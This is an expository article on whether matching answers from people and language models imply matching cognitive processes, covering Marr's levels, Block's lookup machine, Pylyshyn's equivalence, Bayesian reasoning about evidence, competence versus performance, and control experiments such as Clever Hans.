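# Whether similar human and machine answers come from similar cognitive processes

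## What it means for a person and a machine to share a process

People and language models often give the same answers to the same questions. A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text, usually with further training to answer questions and carry out tasks. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Psychologists, philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether the models reach these answers much as people do or by a quite different procedure that happens to give the same results.

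A volunteer opens a news site's homepage, reads two of the articles and marks the site unreliable. A language model receives the text of the same homepage and outputs the word "unreliable". Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) gave people and models a task of this kind in *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, and they hold that the results are similar but the processes are not.

Saying that the volunteer and the model "judged the site the same way" could mean only that their verdicts agree, which can happen even if they reached them by entirely different steps. It could also mean that both were answering the same question, such as whether the site prints falsehoods rather than whether it looks amateurish. Or it could mean that both went through the same steps, such as picking out loaded headlines, recalling the outlet's reputation and weighing one against the other.

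Two systems have an *output match* when they give the same or similar answers to the same inputs. They have a *process match* when they reach their answers by the same steps, at a stated level of description. The level of description is how finely someone describes a system, whether by the problem it solves, the procedure it uses, or the physical machinery that carries out the procedure.

The difference matters in practice because researchers have begun to use models in place of human participants. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026), for example, compares the headline ratings of 522 people with model-generated ratings from the same experiment. The difference also matters for anyone who trusts a machine's judgment. In Scientific American's *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence*, the computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi observes that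 people already ask chatbots for medical advice, legal guidance and rulings on what is true. Whether a machine has beliefs or feelings may depend on both its answers and how it produces them.

### Three levels, one grocery bill

The neuroscientist David Marr proposed the three levels for any system that processes information. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies them to language models. Marr called them the computational, algorithmic and implementation levels. "Computational" misleads many readers because it refers to the problem and its ideal solution, not to the computing. "Problem", "procedure" and "machinery" are plainer names.

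One of Marr's examples was a cash register. Suppose a register adds three prices, $4.75, $3.50 and $1.80, and shows $10.05. A shopper called Ana adds the same prices on paper and gets the same total.

At the level of the problem, Ana and the register both do addition because it meets three requirements for a shopping bill. An empty basket should cost nothing, the order in which the goods reach the till should not change the total, and returning an item should cancel its price. Multiplying the prices would not meet all three. None of this depends on how anyone writes the numbers down or works out the sum.

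The procedure is a choice of how to represent the numbers and what to do with them. Ana writes the prices under each other and starts from the right. The last column gives 5. The next gives 7 + 5 + 8 = 20, so Ana writes 0 and carries 2, and the dollars come to 4 + 3 + 1 + 2 = 10. Many registers store decimal digits and carry in the same way. Another shopper, Ben, works mentally, adding 5, 3.50 and 2 to get 10.50, then subtracting the 25 cents and the 20 cents added by rounding. Ben also gets $10.05, without carrying anything.

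The machinery is whatever physically does the work: nerve cells, a hand and a pencil for Ana, circuits for the register.

| Level | Ana and the register | Ana and Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | Same | Same |
| Procedure | Same | Different |
| Machinery | Different | Same kind |

All three produce the same output for this bill. But Ana's procedure is closer to the register's than to Ben's, even though she and Ben have the same kind of brain.

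### Different material, same procedure

The left-hand column of the table is a small case of what philosophers call multiple realizability, which means that one kind of mental state or process can have more than one relevantly different physical basis. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives memory as an example. Humans remember using the hippocampus, bees use structures called mushroom bodies, and a silicon implant might one day do the same job without nerve cells.

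Hilary Putnam introduced the argument in 1967, against the view that each mental state is a physical and chemical state of the brain. In *The nature of mental states*, Putnam (1975) explains that a defender of that view has to find a physical state that occurs in every creature in pain, whether mammal, reptile or octopus, and that could not occur in any creature incapable of pain. The same goes for every other mental state. A single counterexample would refute the theory, for instance if "hungry" applied to both a mammal and an octopus but went with different physical states in the two. Putnam thought it overwhelmingly probable that such a case exists. He granted that evolution sometimes produces the same structure twice, as with the eyes of octopuses and mammals, which are nearly identical physically though they evolved from different kinds of cells.

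Putnam proposed functional states in place of brain states. He defined them using a table that lists every combination of an internal state and a sensory input, with the probability of each next state and each movement that could follow. Any system whose states follow these probabilities has the functional organization that the table describes, whatever those states are made of. Putnam added that one physical system fits many such tables. A system therefore has a functional organization only relative to a particular description, so two systems can share a coarse table but differ on a more detailed one.

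Putnam called it a truism that similar behaviour is at least some reason to suspect similar functional organization, and a much weaker reason to suspect similar physical details. So even on this view, matching outputs are some evidence of a similar procedure, though this doesn't settle how strong the evidence is in a given case.

Not everyone accepts that multiple realizability is common. One disputed case involves ferrets whose optic nerves experimenters had redirected to the part of the brain that normally handles sound. The animals could still see, in some sense, so tissue that normally supports hearing seemed to be supporting vision. Sceptics replied that the function was not quite the same, since the rewired ferrets saw much worse than normal ones. They also argued that the tissue was less different than it seemed, because the ferrets' auditory cortex had developed some of the anatomy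 of visual cortex.

The argument shows that running on silicon does not by itself prevent a language model from using a human procedure, but it gives no reason to think that the model does use one. We have a separate reason to think that the cash register uses the carrying procedure, because engineers chose that procedure and can open the case and point to it.

### Why "the same process" needs a level

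Ana and the register share a process at the level of procedure but not at the level of machinery. There is no further fact about whether they *really* share one, so two people who disagree without naming a level can both be right.

The number of levels is itself a choice, so naming one takes some care. Marr, in *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, an earlier working paper, listed four, including one between the algorithm and the hardware where an algorithm is committed to particular mechanisms. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) offers a framework for assessing consciousness in AI that has five levels. It keeps Marr's upper two and splits the machinery into a system's intrinsic causal structure, its functions as an organism, and its coupling with an environment. The extra levels matter for attributing mental states. Someone who thinks the right information processing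 is enough for a mind will look for a match in procedure, while someone who thinks a mind requires a living body will want a match further down, however similar the answers or steps are.

Even at the level of procedure, whether two processes count as the same can depend on how we describe them. Suppose a second register converts the prices to binary, adds column by column with carrying, and converts the total back. It follows Ana's procedure if we describe that procedure as "add each column and carry the excess", but not if we describe it as "add decimal digits".

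Computer scientists have met the same difficulty with programs, even though every step of a program can be inspected. They have two standard tests for whether programs are equivalent, and neither captures "the same algorithm". Under the first, two programs are equivalent if they compute the same function, which is far too coarse. *When are two algorithms the same?* (2025) illustrates this with the problem of finding the cheapest set of links that connects all the points of a network. A fast method and an exhaustive search return the same solution, but they are clearly different algorithms. The second test requires identical code, which is too strict for most purposes because renaming a variable would produce a new algorithm.

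*When are two algorithms the same?* (2008) argues that no rule in between can sort all programs into groups, one per algorithm, partly because reasonable people can disagree about particular pairs of programs. The 2025 paper of the same title replaces the yes-or-no answer with a distance between programs, based on chains of transformations that turn one program into another without changing what it computes.

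If "same algorithm" has no sharp definition for programs that people wrote and can read, it is unlikely to have one for brains and neural networks. Claims that a person and a machine share a process should therefore be limited to specific steps, such as "both recall the outlet's reputation before reading the articles", so that evidence can support or undermine them.

Engineers choose a cash register's procedure and then build a device to carry it out, so the procedure is easy to distinguish from the machinery. Ku and colleagues note that neural networks blur this line. Nobody writes a trained network's procedure, which is stored in billions of numerical connection strengths called weights. A description can also be right at one level and wrong at the next. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) argues that explanations in terms of symbols and rules may remain useful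 for stating what problem a mind solves, even if the steps it takes to solve that problem involve no explicit rules.

Most of the dispute about people and language models concerns the procedures they use. *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (Shah, Warstadt and colleagues, 2026) uses Marr's levels of analysis to describe the worry that a model may match people at the top level, because it solves the same task, but differ one level down, because it uses different representations, algorithms or search strategies.

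### How a language model produces an answer

Suppose the input ends with "This news site is". Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. The network then replaces each token with an embedding, a long list of numbers learned in training. Tokens that occur in similar contexts tend to get similar lists.

The lists pass through a stack of layers. In each layer an operation called self-attention lets the list at one position take in information from other positions, so that the numbers standing for "site" come to reflect the headlines that appeared earlier in the text. Further operations transform each list separately. Out of the last layer comes a probability for every token in the vocabulary, given everything so far:

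$$P(w_{t+1} \mid w_1, \dots, w_t)$$

Here $w_1$ to $w_t$ are the tokens already present and $w_{t+1}$ is the next one. The distribution might give "unreliable" a probability of 0.6 and "reliable" 0.2, with the rest spread over thousands of other tokens. The software picks one token, either the most probable or a random draw weighted by the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. It repeats this loop hundreds or thousands of times to produce a long answer.

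The weights come from training. The network processes an enormous amount of text, and at each point an automatic procedure adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that came next.

The sources differ on which problem the model solves at Marr's top level. Ku and colleagues start from the training objective, predicting the next token, because the designers explicitly specified it. When Shah and colleagues speak of a match at that level, they mean the task at hand, such as completing a visual pattern or, in the present example, rating a news site. A model and a volunteer can share that task without sharing the training objective.

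Researchers also disagree about how much prediction involves. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc, 2025) describes text generation as a random walk from token to token and concludes that models track patterns in language, not facts about the world. Ku and colleagues think that accurate prediction requires implicit inferences about the events that the words describe. The random walk doesn't settle this disagreement, because it describes how the software draws tokens once it has the probabilities, and the disagreement is about how the network computes those probabilities.

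Most models that the public uses have had further training. In one common method, people compare or rate a model's answers, and the training shifts the weights towards the kind of answer they prefer. After this training, a model's answers may not reflect the associations it learned earlier. When asked directly whether women are poor managers, GPT-4 warned against stereotyping, but in a word-association task that Ku and colleagues describe, it often paired "Ben" with *management* and "Julia" with *home*.

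Many recent models also write out reasoning before the final answer. The model takes these intermediate tokens as input like any others, so later steps can build on earlier ones. This provides a visible sequence of steps to compare with human thought, but those steps did not necessarily determine the answer. Shah and colleagues point to cases in which the written reasoning rationalizes an answer the network had already reached.

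Finally, a model can use tools. It outputs a command, other software runs it, and the result is added to the model's input. The agents that Loru and colleagues built on Gemini 2.0 Flash could download a site's homepage and up to two of its articles before giving a verdict. A model given only a web address must rely on the information about the outlet stored in its weights, while one with a browser can read what the site published that morning. The steps that lead to the verdict differ even if the network is the same, so a comparison with a human reader has to specify whether the model could use tools.

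## Why the same answers can come from different processes

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a test of what they write. A human interrogator exchanges typed messages with two hidden witnesses, a person and a machine, and each tries to convince the interrogator that it is the person. The machine passes if the interrogator cannot reliably tell them apart. This procedure, now called the Turing test, compares only the witnesses' replies, not how they produce them.

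Language models can now pass the Turing test. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) recruited 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 people from an online research platform. Interrogators chatted with a person and a machine side by side for five minutes, then picked the one they thought was human. They chose GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model from February 2025, over the real person in 73% of its games. Random guessing would have given 50%. They chose ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s included to check that they were paying attention, in 23% of its games.

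GPT-4.5 won 73% of its games only when its instructions told it to play an introverted 19-year-old who likes internet culture, writes very short messages and never ends one with a full stop. When the instructions told it only to convince the interrogator that it was human, it won 36%. Style mattered to the interrogators, who made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Jones and Bergen argue that style can't be the whole explanation, because to win a game the model had to seem more human than an actual human. But they describe the test as a measure of humanlikeness, and a short chat about someone's day contains little information about how either witness composes a reply.

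Konigsberg (2026), in *Beyond Behavior*, argues that Turing's proposal was also a decision about what evidence counts, and that it has constrained AI research for seven decades. *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), in which CHIA, a University of Cambridge centre, summarises an article in *Science*, reports that researchers largely abandoned the test as a formal benchmark years ago, but that its focus on human-like intelligence still influences how people talk about AI.

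### A machine that looks up its answers

The best-known objection to judging by outputs is a thought experiment in the philosopher Ned Block's 1981 paper *Psychologism and Behaviorism*. Programmers list every conversation that two parties could type in an hour in which one party's remarks all make sense. The list is enormous but finite, and a simple machine stores it. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with that sentence, picks one at random and prints the next line. After each reply, it searches again for conversations that match everything typed so far. To give the machine a consistent personality, the programmers might write the answers that Block's fictional Aunt Bertha would give.

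Block's machine would pass any one-hour Turing test, yet he says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it prints a clever pun, one of its programmers thought of the pun in advance. Block compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other, which makes his games look brilliant without requiring any skill at chess.

Block thought that something could be intelligent without processing information the way humans do. The same paper imagines Martians who behave exactly as we do, and even contribute to our journals, but have very different psychological mechanisms. Block says it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent. Whether a machine is intelligent is therefore a separate question from whether it shares our process. The Martians, like the lookup machine, would match our outputs without sharing our process.

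Block argued that the lookup machine only has to be logically possible, because his target was a definition of intelligence, and one conceivable counterexample is enough to defeat a definition. He was replying to the objection that nobody could build the machine. By his rough estimate, an hour's test needs 100 sentences, each drawn from about $10^{15}$ meaningful ones, which makes $10^{1500}$ possible conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, raises a different objection, that the table could be an optimized version of a program that models a mind, in which case we could not simply assume that it is unintelligent.

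Shieber (2006), in *Does the Turing Test Demonstrate Intelligence or Not?*, accepts Block's logical point and asks what a test could establish about machines that can physically exist. A lookup table grows exponentially with the length of the conversation, so a store of $S$ bits can cover only conversations of about $\log_2 S$ bits. Shieber takes an estimate of $10^{120}$ bits for the information capacity of the universe and generously rounds it up to $10^{200}$:

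$$\log_2 10^{200} \approx 664 \text{ bits}$$

English carries about one bit per character, so this limit is roughly 140 words, or less than a minute of speech. Any longer conversation would expose a machine that relied on memorized replies. Shieber later tightened the argument in *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014) by including the time signals take to travel inside such a machine. His blog post *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015) puts the new limit at a few seconds.

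The same arithmetic works for language models. Llama-3.1-405B, which won 56% of its games in Jones and Bergen's study when posing as the 19-year-old, has 405 billion weights. At 16 bits each, they hold about 6.5 trillion bits, and the base-2 logarithm of that is about 43. The model could therefore store a complete table only for exchanges of about 43 characters, or nine words, so it isn't looking up whole five-minute conversations. This rules out only one of many non-human processes.

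### Weak and strong equivalence

The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn introduced the standard terms for distinguishing output matches from process matches. Two systems are *weakly equivalent* if their outputs match, and *strongly equivalent* if they also run the same program, which is a process match at Marr's level of procedure. Varma (2014), in *The subjective meaning of cognitive architecture*, treats Pylyshyn's levels, along with similar schemes by Allen Newell and John Anderson, as parallel to Marr's.

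Ana and Ben, the shoppers who added up a bill in different ways, are weakly equivalent. We could tell their procedures apart by timing them instead of asking them. Ana should slow down when there are many carries, while Ben should slow down when the prices are far from round numbers. Psychologists look for similar evidence in which problems take longer, which errors people make, and what intermediate results they reach. Pylyshyn warned that a theorist who is free to adjust both the mind's basic operations and the steps built from them can fit almost any data, so both need independent support. He proposed that an operation counts as basic only if a person's goals and beliefs cannot change how it works.

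In 1978 Anderson argued that psychologists can never determine from behaviour what form a mental representation takes. They were then debating whether people store images as something like pictures or sentences. Suppose someone has to say which of two towns is further north and takes longer when the towns are close together. They might be inspecting a mental map, on which nearby dots are hard to tell apart, or recalling two written latitudes and comparing them by a method that takes longer when the numbers are similar. Each theory pairs a representation with a process, and both predict the same delays.

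Anderson's argument was general. Let one theory apply a process $P$ to a representation $r$. Take any other representation $r' = g(r)$ that preserves all the information in $r$, so that the inverse $g^{-1}$ recovers it. A rival theory can then use the process

$$P' = g \circ P \circ g^{-1}$$

which translates $r'$ back into $r$, does what the original theory does, and translates the result into the new format. The rival predicts every answer that the original predicts. Anderson concluded that behaviour can test only the pair, though he allowed that physiological evidence might decide between representations.

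Frederick Hayes-Roth and Pylyshyn both replied in 1979. One objection was that the translations take work, so the rival should be slower or need more resources unless its author adds assumptions to hide the extra work. Pylyshyn also objected that the construction guarantees only weak equivalence, which nobody had taken as the goal. The rival's predictions come from the theory it copies, and it may look contrived once psychologists require the same representations and operations to explain many different tasks. These replies give good reasons to prefer one theory to another, but they don't show that matching answers alone could decide between them.

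*Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* argues that processing times and verbal reports can help us choose between computational models only if each type of computational state corresponds to a type of brain state. Response times, for example, can help us count steps only if a given kind of step takes a predictable amount of time, and how long a step takes depends on the machinery that carries it out.

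### Two ways to search a list

A classic memory experiment shows that response times can mislead. In 1966 the psychologist Saul Sternberg showed volunteers a short list of digits, such as 3, 8, 1, 6, and then a test digit. They pulled one lever if the test digit had been on the list and another if it had not. Each extra digit on the list added about 38 milliseconds to the response time. Sternberg concluded that people compare the test digit with the remembered digits one at a time. Because the increase was the same for "yes" and "no" answers, he also concluded that they check the whole list even after finding a match.

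To see why the straight line doesn't prove a one-at-a-time search, suppose that each comparison lasts a random time with an exponential distribution and a mean of 38 ms. Its rate is then $v = 1/38$ per millisecond. An exponential process has no memory, in the sense that its expected remaining time is the same however long it has already run. A serial search through $k$ digits takes

$$E[T] = \frac{k}{v} = 38k \text{ ms}$$

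on average, plus a fixed time for seeing the digit and moving the lever.

Now suppose all the comparisons start at once but share the same fixed capacity $v$. When $n$ comparisons are still running, each proceeds at rate $v/n$. Their combined rate is $n \times v/n = v$, so the average wait for the next one to finish is again 38 ms. The comparisons still running then divide its share of the capacity. For a list of four digits, the two searches go as follows.

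| Comparisons left | Serial search | Parallel search | Average wait for next finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | One running, rate 1/38 | Four running, rate 1/152 each | 38 ms |
| 3 | One running, rate 1/38 | Three running, rate 1/114 each | 38 ms |
| 2 | One running, rate 1/38 | Two running, rate 1/76 each | 38 ms |
| 1 | One running, rate 1/38 | One running, rate 1/38 | 38 ms |

Both searches take 152 ms on average, and their response times have the same distribution, so more trials of the same experiment would not distinguish the two models.

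The data do rule out some parallel searches. If every comparison ran at the full rate however many others were running, the average total time would be 38 ms for one digit, 57 for two, 70 for three and 79 for four. Those increases shrink with each added digit, whereas the times Sternberg measured rose in a nearly straight line. James Townsend, who worked out much of the mathematics of this mimicry in the 1970s, later helped to develop experiments that slow down individual comparisons. Slowing two comparisons in a serial search adds both delays to the total time, but in a parallel search with independent comparisons the delays overlap, so the total increases by less than their sum. The method assumes that slowing one comparison does not affect the others, but it can distinguish models that Sternberg's original design could not.

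### How much a match is worth

An output match can still be evidence of a process match, and Bayes' rule gives its strength. Let $S$ be the hypothesis that a person and a model use the same process, $D$ the hypothesis that they use different ones, and $M$ the observation that their answers match. Then

$$P(S \mid M) = \frac{P(M \mid S)\,P(S)}{P(M \mid S)\,P(S) + P(M \mid D)\,P(D)}$$

Matching answers support $S$ over $D$ only to the extent that they are more likely under $S$ than under $D$. If they are equally likely under both hypotheses, observing them gives no reason to favor either one.

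$P(M \mid D)$ is often high for language models. A model can give humanlike answers to a question simply because its training text contains many human answers to similar questions. The text may even include the test itself and its usual results.

Suppose we start with a probability of 0.3 that the process is the same. A model then gives the common human answer to a familiar question, which has a probability of 0.9 if the process is the same and 0.8 if it is different. These numbers are only for illustration:

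$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.3}{0.9 \times 0.3 + 0.8 \times 0.7} = \frac{0.27}{0.83} \approx 0.33$$

The match has moved us from 0.3 to 0.33. Now suppose that the model instead makes a rare and peculiar error that people also make. Say that this has a probability of 0.6 if the process is the same but only 0.05 if it is different:

$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.3}{0.6 \times 0.3 + 0.05 \times 0.7} = \frac{0.18}{0.215} \approx 0.84$$

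The error is less likely than the common answer under either hypothesis, but it is twelve times as likely under a shared process as under a different one. It would be much weaker evidence for a shared process if the training text described the error, because a model could then reproduce it from the description.

Ten independent matches of the familiar kind would raise the probability from 0.3 to about 0.58. Ten matches on similar questions would usually raise it less, because they are rarely independent. If training on human text explains the first match, it probably explains the other nine as well.

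We routinely make the same inference about other people, and it is much safer there because two adults have the same kind of brain, have developed in broadly similar ways and have similar limits on memory and attention. Neither has read billions of pages of other people's answers. If the starting probability is 0.9 instead of 0.3, the familiar match raises it only to about 0.91, so our confidence comes almost entirely from what we already knew about people. This is also why an exam can work well for students and badly for machines. The examiner relies on assumptions that hold for students but may be false of a model, such as that a candidate cannot have memorized every published question.

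Even between people the inference can fail at a fine level of description, as it would with Ana and Ben.

### Is the inference a fallacy?

Olivia Guest and Andrea Martin argued in 2023 that researchers who compare neural networks with brains and behaviour often commit a basic logical error called affirming the consequent. These researchers assume that if a model works like a person, its outputs will resemble a person's, and then conclude from the resemblance that the model works like a person. This is like arguing that because rain wets the street, a wet street means it rained, when a street-cleaning lorry could also have wet it.

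Lin (2024), in *Large language models as linguistic simulators and cognitive models in human research*, makes a similar criticism, calling the error the "alignment as explanation fallacy". The criticism is clearly right about deduction, but scientists hardly ever deduce a mechanism from data. They more often use inference to the best explanation, accepting a hypothesis because it explains the evidence better than its rivals do. Someone who sees a whole town wet, including the roofs and gardens, can reasonably conclude that it rained, because a lorry wetting the streets would not explain the wet roofs. Read as a deduction, the same argument would affirm the consequent.

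The criticism applies when a researcher reports a good fit without considering what else would produce it, but it is much weaker if the researcher names the rival explanations and shows that they predict something different. In the Bayesian form, this means giving a reason to think that $P(M \mid D)$ is low. Anyone making the case for language models always has at least one rival explanation to address, which is that the model learned to reproduce human answers from human text.

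### When the answers differ

Lin calls a close match necessary but not sufficient for equivalence. It isn't strictly necessary, though, because a system can fail a test for reasons unrelated to the process under study. A mismatch therefore doesn't prove that the processes differ.

Cognitive scientists distinguish *competence*, what a system is able to do, from *performance*, what it does under particular test conditions. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a child who fails a test about other people's false beliefs because she doesn't understand the wording of the question. In 2020 the psychologist Chaz Firestone argued that comparisons of people and machines need the same distinction. He discussed images that look like static to us but that an image classifier labels as an object, such as a bagel. These labels make the classifier's vision seem utterly unlike ours,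 partly because it had to choose from a fixed list with no option to report static. When Zhenglong Zhou and Firestone gave people a similar choice, most of them picked the machine's label over a random alternative.

Test conditions often favour people. They may get instructions, practice trials and attention checks, as *Agentic Large Language Models* notes, while a model gets one unfamiliar question with no examples. Some models also lack the skill that the answer format requires. A 2024 study by Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank, which the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, found that several fairly small models did badly when asked to judge whether sentences were grammatical, even though the probabilities they assigned to the sentences distinguished grammatical ones from ungrammatical ones.

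Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf call mistakes of this sort *anthropocentric bias* and describe two forms. An evaluator may overlook something incidental, such as an answer format or a limit on output length, that keeps a model from showing an ability it has. Or an evaluator may conclude that a model lacks an ability because it succeeds by a non-human method. Someone who dismissed Block's Martians would be making this second mistake. One can hold that a model really can do arithmetic but does it differently from us.

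Bayes' rule applies to mismatches the same way it applies to matches. A mismatch counts against a shared process only if it is more likely under different processes than under a shared one. If an awkward format would make the model fail whether or not it shares the human process, the failure is not evidence about the process.

Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, found both kinds of misleading result in one experiment. Each of their 480 visual puzzles shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. They asked three models from 2025 for both the finished grid and the rule in words, and compared the models' rules with those people had given in an earlier study.

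When the models received the grids as tables of numbers, with each number standing for a colour, OpenAI's o3 answered about 76% of the puzzles correctly, compared with 73% for people who saw pictures. But about 27% of o3's correct answers came with a rule that was wrong or missed the intended idea, compared with about 7% of people's. In one puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rule was to sort the shapes by size and then by colour number, and remove the first two. That rule fits the examples, but it depends on numbers that were assigned to the colours arbitrarily.

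When the models received pictures, their scores fell sharply and understated how often they found the intended rule. Gemini produced a correct grid for only 5.8% of the puzzles but stated the intended rule for 23.5%. It often failed at another step, such as working out the size of the grid from the image.

Beger and colleagues found that the models' stated rules agreed with their grids in over 90% of the cases examined, so the rules are informative, but this doesn't prove that they produced the grids. The comparison with people is also uneven, because nobody has tested whether people given tables of numbers would take the same shortcuts, and about 19% of the human rules for correct answers were missing or too unclear to classify. Still, the study gives good reason to doubt that either a right or a wrong answer reveals the process behind it.

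### Applying the inference to ourselves

People may also infer from similar answers that they themselves work like language models. Capraro (2026) calls this belief *LLMorphism*, after "large language model" (LLM), and treats it as a bias. It is the reverse of the more familiar habit of attributing human minds to machines.

Capraro suggests two ways the belief could spread. People who notice that models and humans produce similar language may attribute other features of the models to human thought. People may also borrow metaphors from AI, describing a false memory as a "hallucination" or an upbringing as "training data", much as earlier generations borrowed from hydraulics, clockwork and computers. Capraro worries that teachers could come to accept fluent answers as understanding, or that doctors could give too much weight to what patients say and too little to how they look. These are hypotheses,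 and Capraro says there is no direct evidence yet of how common the belief is or what effects it has.

If similar language doesn't show that models think like people, it doesn't show that people think like models either, because sharing a process is symmetrical. Some specific comparisons may still be correct, since an invalid argument can have a true conclusion. Capraro accepts that people also predict, imitate and recombine what they have learned, and objects only to treating these partial similarities as a general theory of human thought.

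### Tests that could tell the difference

To avoid these problems, researchers can look for situations in which different processes would give different answers. Melanie Mitchell argued for such tests in a 2026 article in AI Magazine that sets out six principles for evaluating AI models. Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026) reports Mitchell's view that AI is a form of "alien intelligence" with non-human mechanisms. The principles don't depend on that view, and would be just as useful to someone who suspected that the mechanisms were similar.

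Mitchell takes the methods from research on babies and animals, who can't explain how they reach an answer. Researchers following the principles watch for their own tendency to see human traits everywhere, run control experiments to test alternative explanations, and vary the test items. The principles also include investigating mechanisms, separating competence from performance, studying errors, and publishing negative results.

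The standard example of a control experiment is the case of Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that answered arithmetic questions by tapping a hoof. A board of experts declared the ability genuine in 1904. The psychologist Oscar Pfungst then tried questioners who didn't know the answer themselves, and the horse failed. It also failed when it couldn't see the questioner's face. Hans had learned to stop tapping when the questioner's expression changed. Asking more sums in the usual way would never have revealed this, because Hans could have answered correctly either by doing arithmetic or by reading faces. Pfungst's trials revealed it by removing the facial cue.

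Mitchell and Martha Lewis ran a similar test with analogies. An earlier study had found that GPT-3, a model from 2020, did about as well as people on puzzles such as "if *abc* changes to *abd*, what should *pqrs* change to?" Mitchell and Lewis rewrote the puzzles with a shuffled alphabet or with symbols in place of letters, stating the new order each time. People did about as well as before, but GPT-3 and the later GPT models they tested did substantially worse. We would expect this if the models' success had depended partly on the familiar order of the alphabet. The result doesn't show how today's newer models would do.

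Work of this kind is slow. In 2007, a research group reported that babies prefer a puppet that helps another puppet up a hill to one that pushes it down. In 2012, a different group pointed out that the climbing puppet had bounced at the top only in the helping scenes, and found that babies' choices followed the bouncing. The original study's lead author responded in 2015 with new experiments and criticized the rival group's puppets. In 2024, researchers who had repeated the original study in 37 laboratories reported no significant preference for the helper.

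## How human judgment is divided into stages

Psychologists usually divide judgment into stages with different functions, such as perceiving, remembering or checking one's confidence. They infer these stages from how long people take to respond, what slows them down, and which abilities survive brain damage.

### Timing the steps

In 1850 Hermann von Helmholtz showed that nerve impulses travel at only about 30 metres per second. According to *Measuring the Speed of Mental Processing* (2004), this led people to suspect that thoughts might also take measurable time. In 1868 the Dutch physiologist Franciscus Donders tried to time the parts of a thought by giving people tasks that he believed differed by one step. In the simplest task, they always made the same response to a single signal. In a harder one, several signals could appear and they responded to only one, so they also had to tell the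 signals apart. In the hardest, every signal had its own response, so they had to choose a response as well. If people took 200, 240 and 290 milliseconds on average, Donders would conclude that telling the signals apart took 40 milliseconds and choosing a response took 50.

This subtraction works only if the extra step leaves the other steps unchanged, an assumption called pure insertion. It can easily fail. For example, people can prepare their response in advance when they expect a single signal, but not when they have to choose.

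Saul Sternberg, who ran the experiment on remembered lists of digits, proposed a way round this problem in *The discovery of processing stages* (1969). His additive-factor method keeps the task the same and makes parts of it harder. Suppose a task has two stages, $A$ and $B$, one after the other. A factor $F$ lengthens only stage $A$, and a factor $G$ lengthens only stage $B$. The average response time is then

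$$RT(F, G) = T_A(F) + T_B(G)$$

and changing both factors adds exactly the sum of their separate delays. If two factors instead amplify each other's effects, they probably act on the same stage.

In a 1982 experiment, Andries Sanders and two colleagues used this method to study sleep loss (Sternberg, 2001, *Separate modifiability, mental modules, and the use of pure and composite measures*). Sixteen volunteers saw a digit from 2 to 5 and said a number aloud, both after a normal night and after a night awake in the laboratory. Sometimes extra dots obscured the digit, and sometimes the volunteers had to follow an unfamiliar rule, saying "three" for 2, "four" for 3, and so on.

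The unfamiliar rule delayed responses by about the same amount whether or not the digit was obscured, and whether or not the volunteers had slept. But a sleepless night added only 17 ms when the digit was clear, but 98 ms when it was obscured. This suggests that identifying the digit and selecting the response are separate stages, and that sleep loss slows only the identification. Other researchers had compared performance on many different tasks and concluded that sleepiness impairs all thinking. Sternberg points out that every task may involve some perception, so a purely perceptual problem could look like a general one.

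### What brain damage spares

If a patient loses one ability and keeps another, the lost ability might just have been the harder one. Psychologists therefore look for a *double dissociation*, in which a second patient shows the reverse pattern. In a well-known example from memory research, a motorcycle accident in 1981 left a Canadian man known as K.C. unable to recall a single event from his life, but he could still play chess and knew many facts he had learned before the accident. People with semantic dementia have nearly the opposite problem. They lose the meanings of words and objects but often remember recent events fairly well.

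Such cases are good evidence that two abilities depend on partly different parts of the brain. They are weaker evidence about the steps within either ability, because a task such as describing last weekend involves many operations and the damage could affect any of them. Researchers have also produced double dissociations by damaging artificial neural networks that had no separate parts, although Sternberg notes a counterargument that this happens only in fairly small networks.

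### Seven stages and one headline

Quattrociocchi and colleagues divide human judgment into seven stages, which fall into six broad kinds. To illustrate the stages, suppose Carla, who drinks four cups of coffee a day, sees the headline "Coffee raises risk of heart disease, study finds" on an article her uncle shared from a health site.

| Stage | Kind | What Carla does |
|---|---|---|
| Sensory and social information | Perceptual | Sees the words, a photo and her uncle's name |
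| Perceptual and situational parsing | Perceptual | Takes the post as a news report, not a joke or an advert |
| Memory, intuitions and learned concepts | Memorial | Recalls that the site withdrew a story last spring |
| Emotion, motivation and goals | Motivational | Feels alarmed and hopes the claim is false |
| Reasoning and information integration | Integrative | Weighs the study against the site's record |
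| Metacognitive calibration and error-monitoring | Metacognitive | Notices that she is unsure and looks for another report |
| Value-sensitive judgment | Value-setting | Decides how sure she must be before she cuts down on coffee or warns a friend |

Carla's recollection of the withdrawn story is an event memory, tied to a time and place. Her understanding of what it means to withdraw a story is a concept she could have learned from many sources. Endel Tulving distinguished these two kinds of memory in 1972, calling them episodic and semantic. They can contribute separately to a judgment, so in a few years Carla may still think of the site as unreliable but no longer remember why. Quattrociocchi and colleagues also include intuitions that appear very early in life, such as the expectation that solid objects don't pass through each other.

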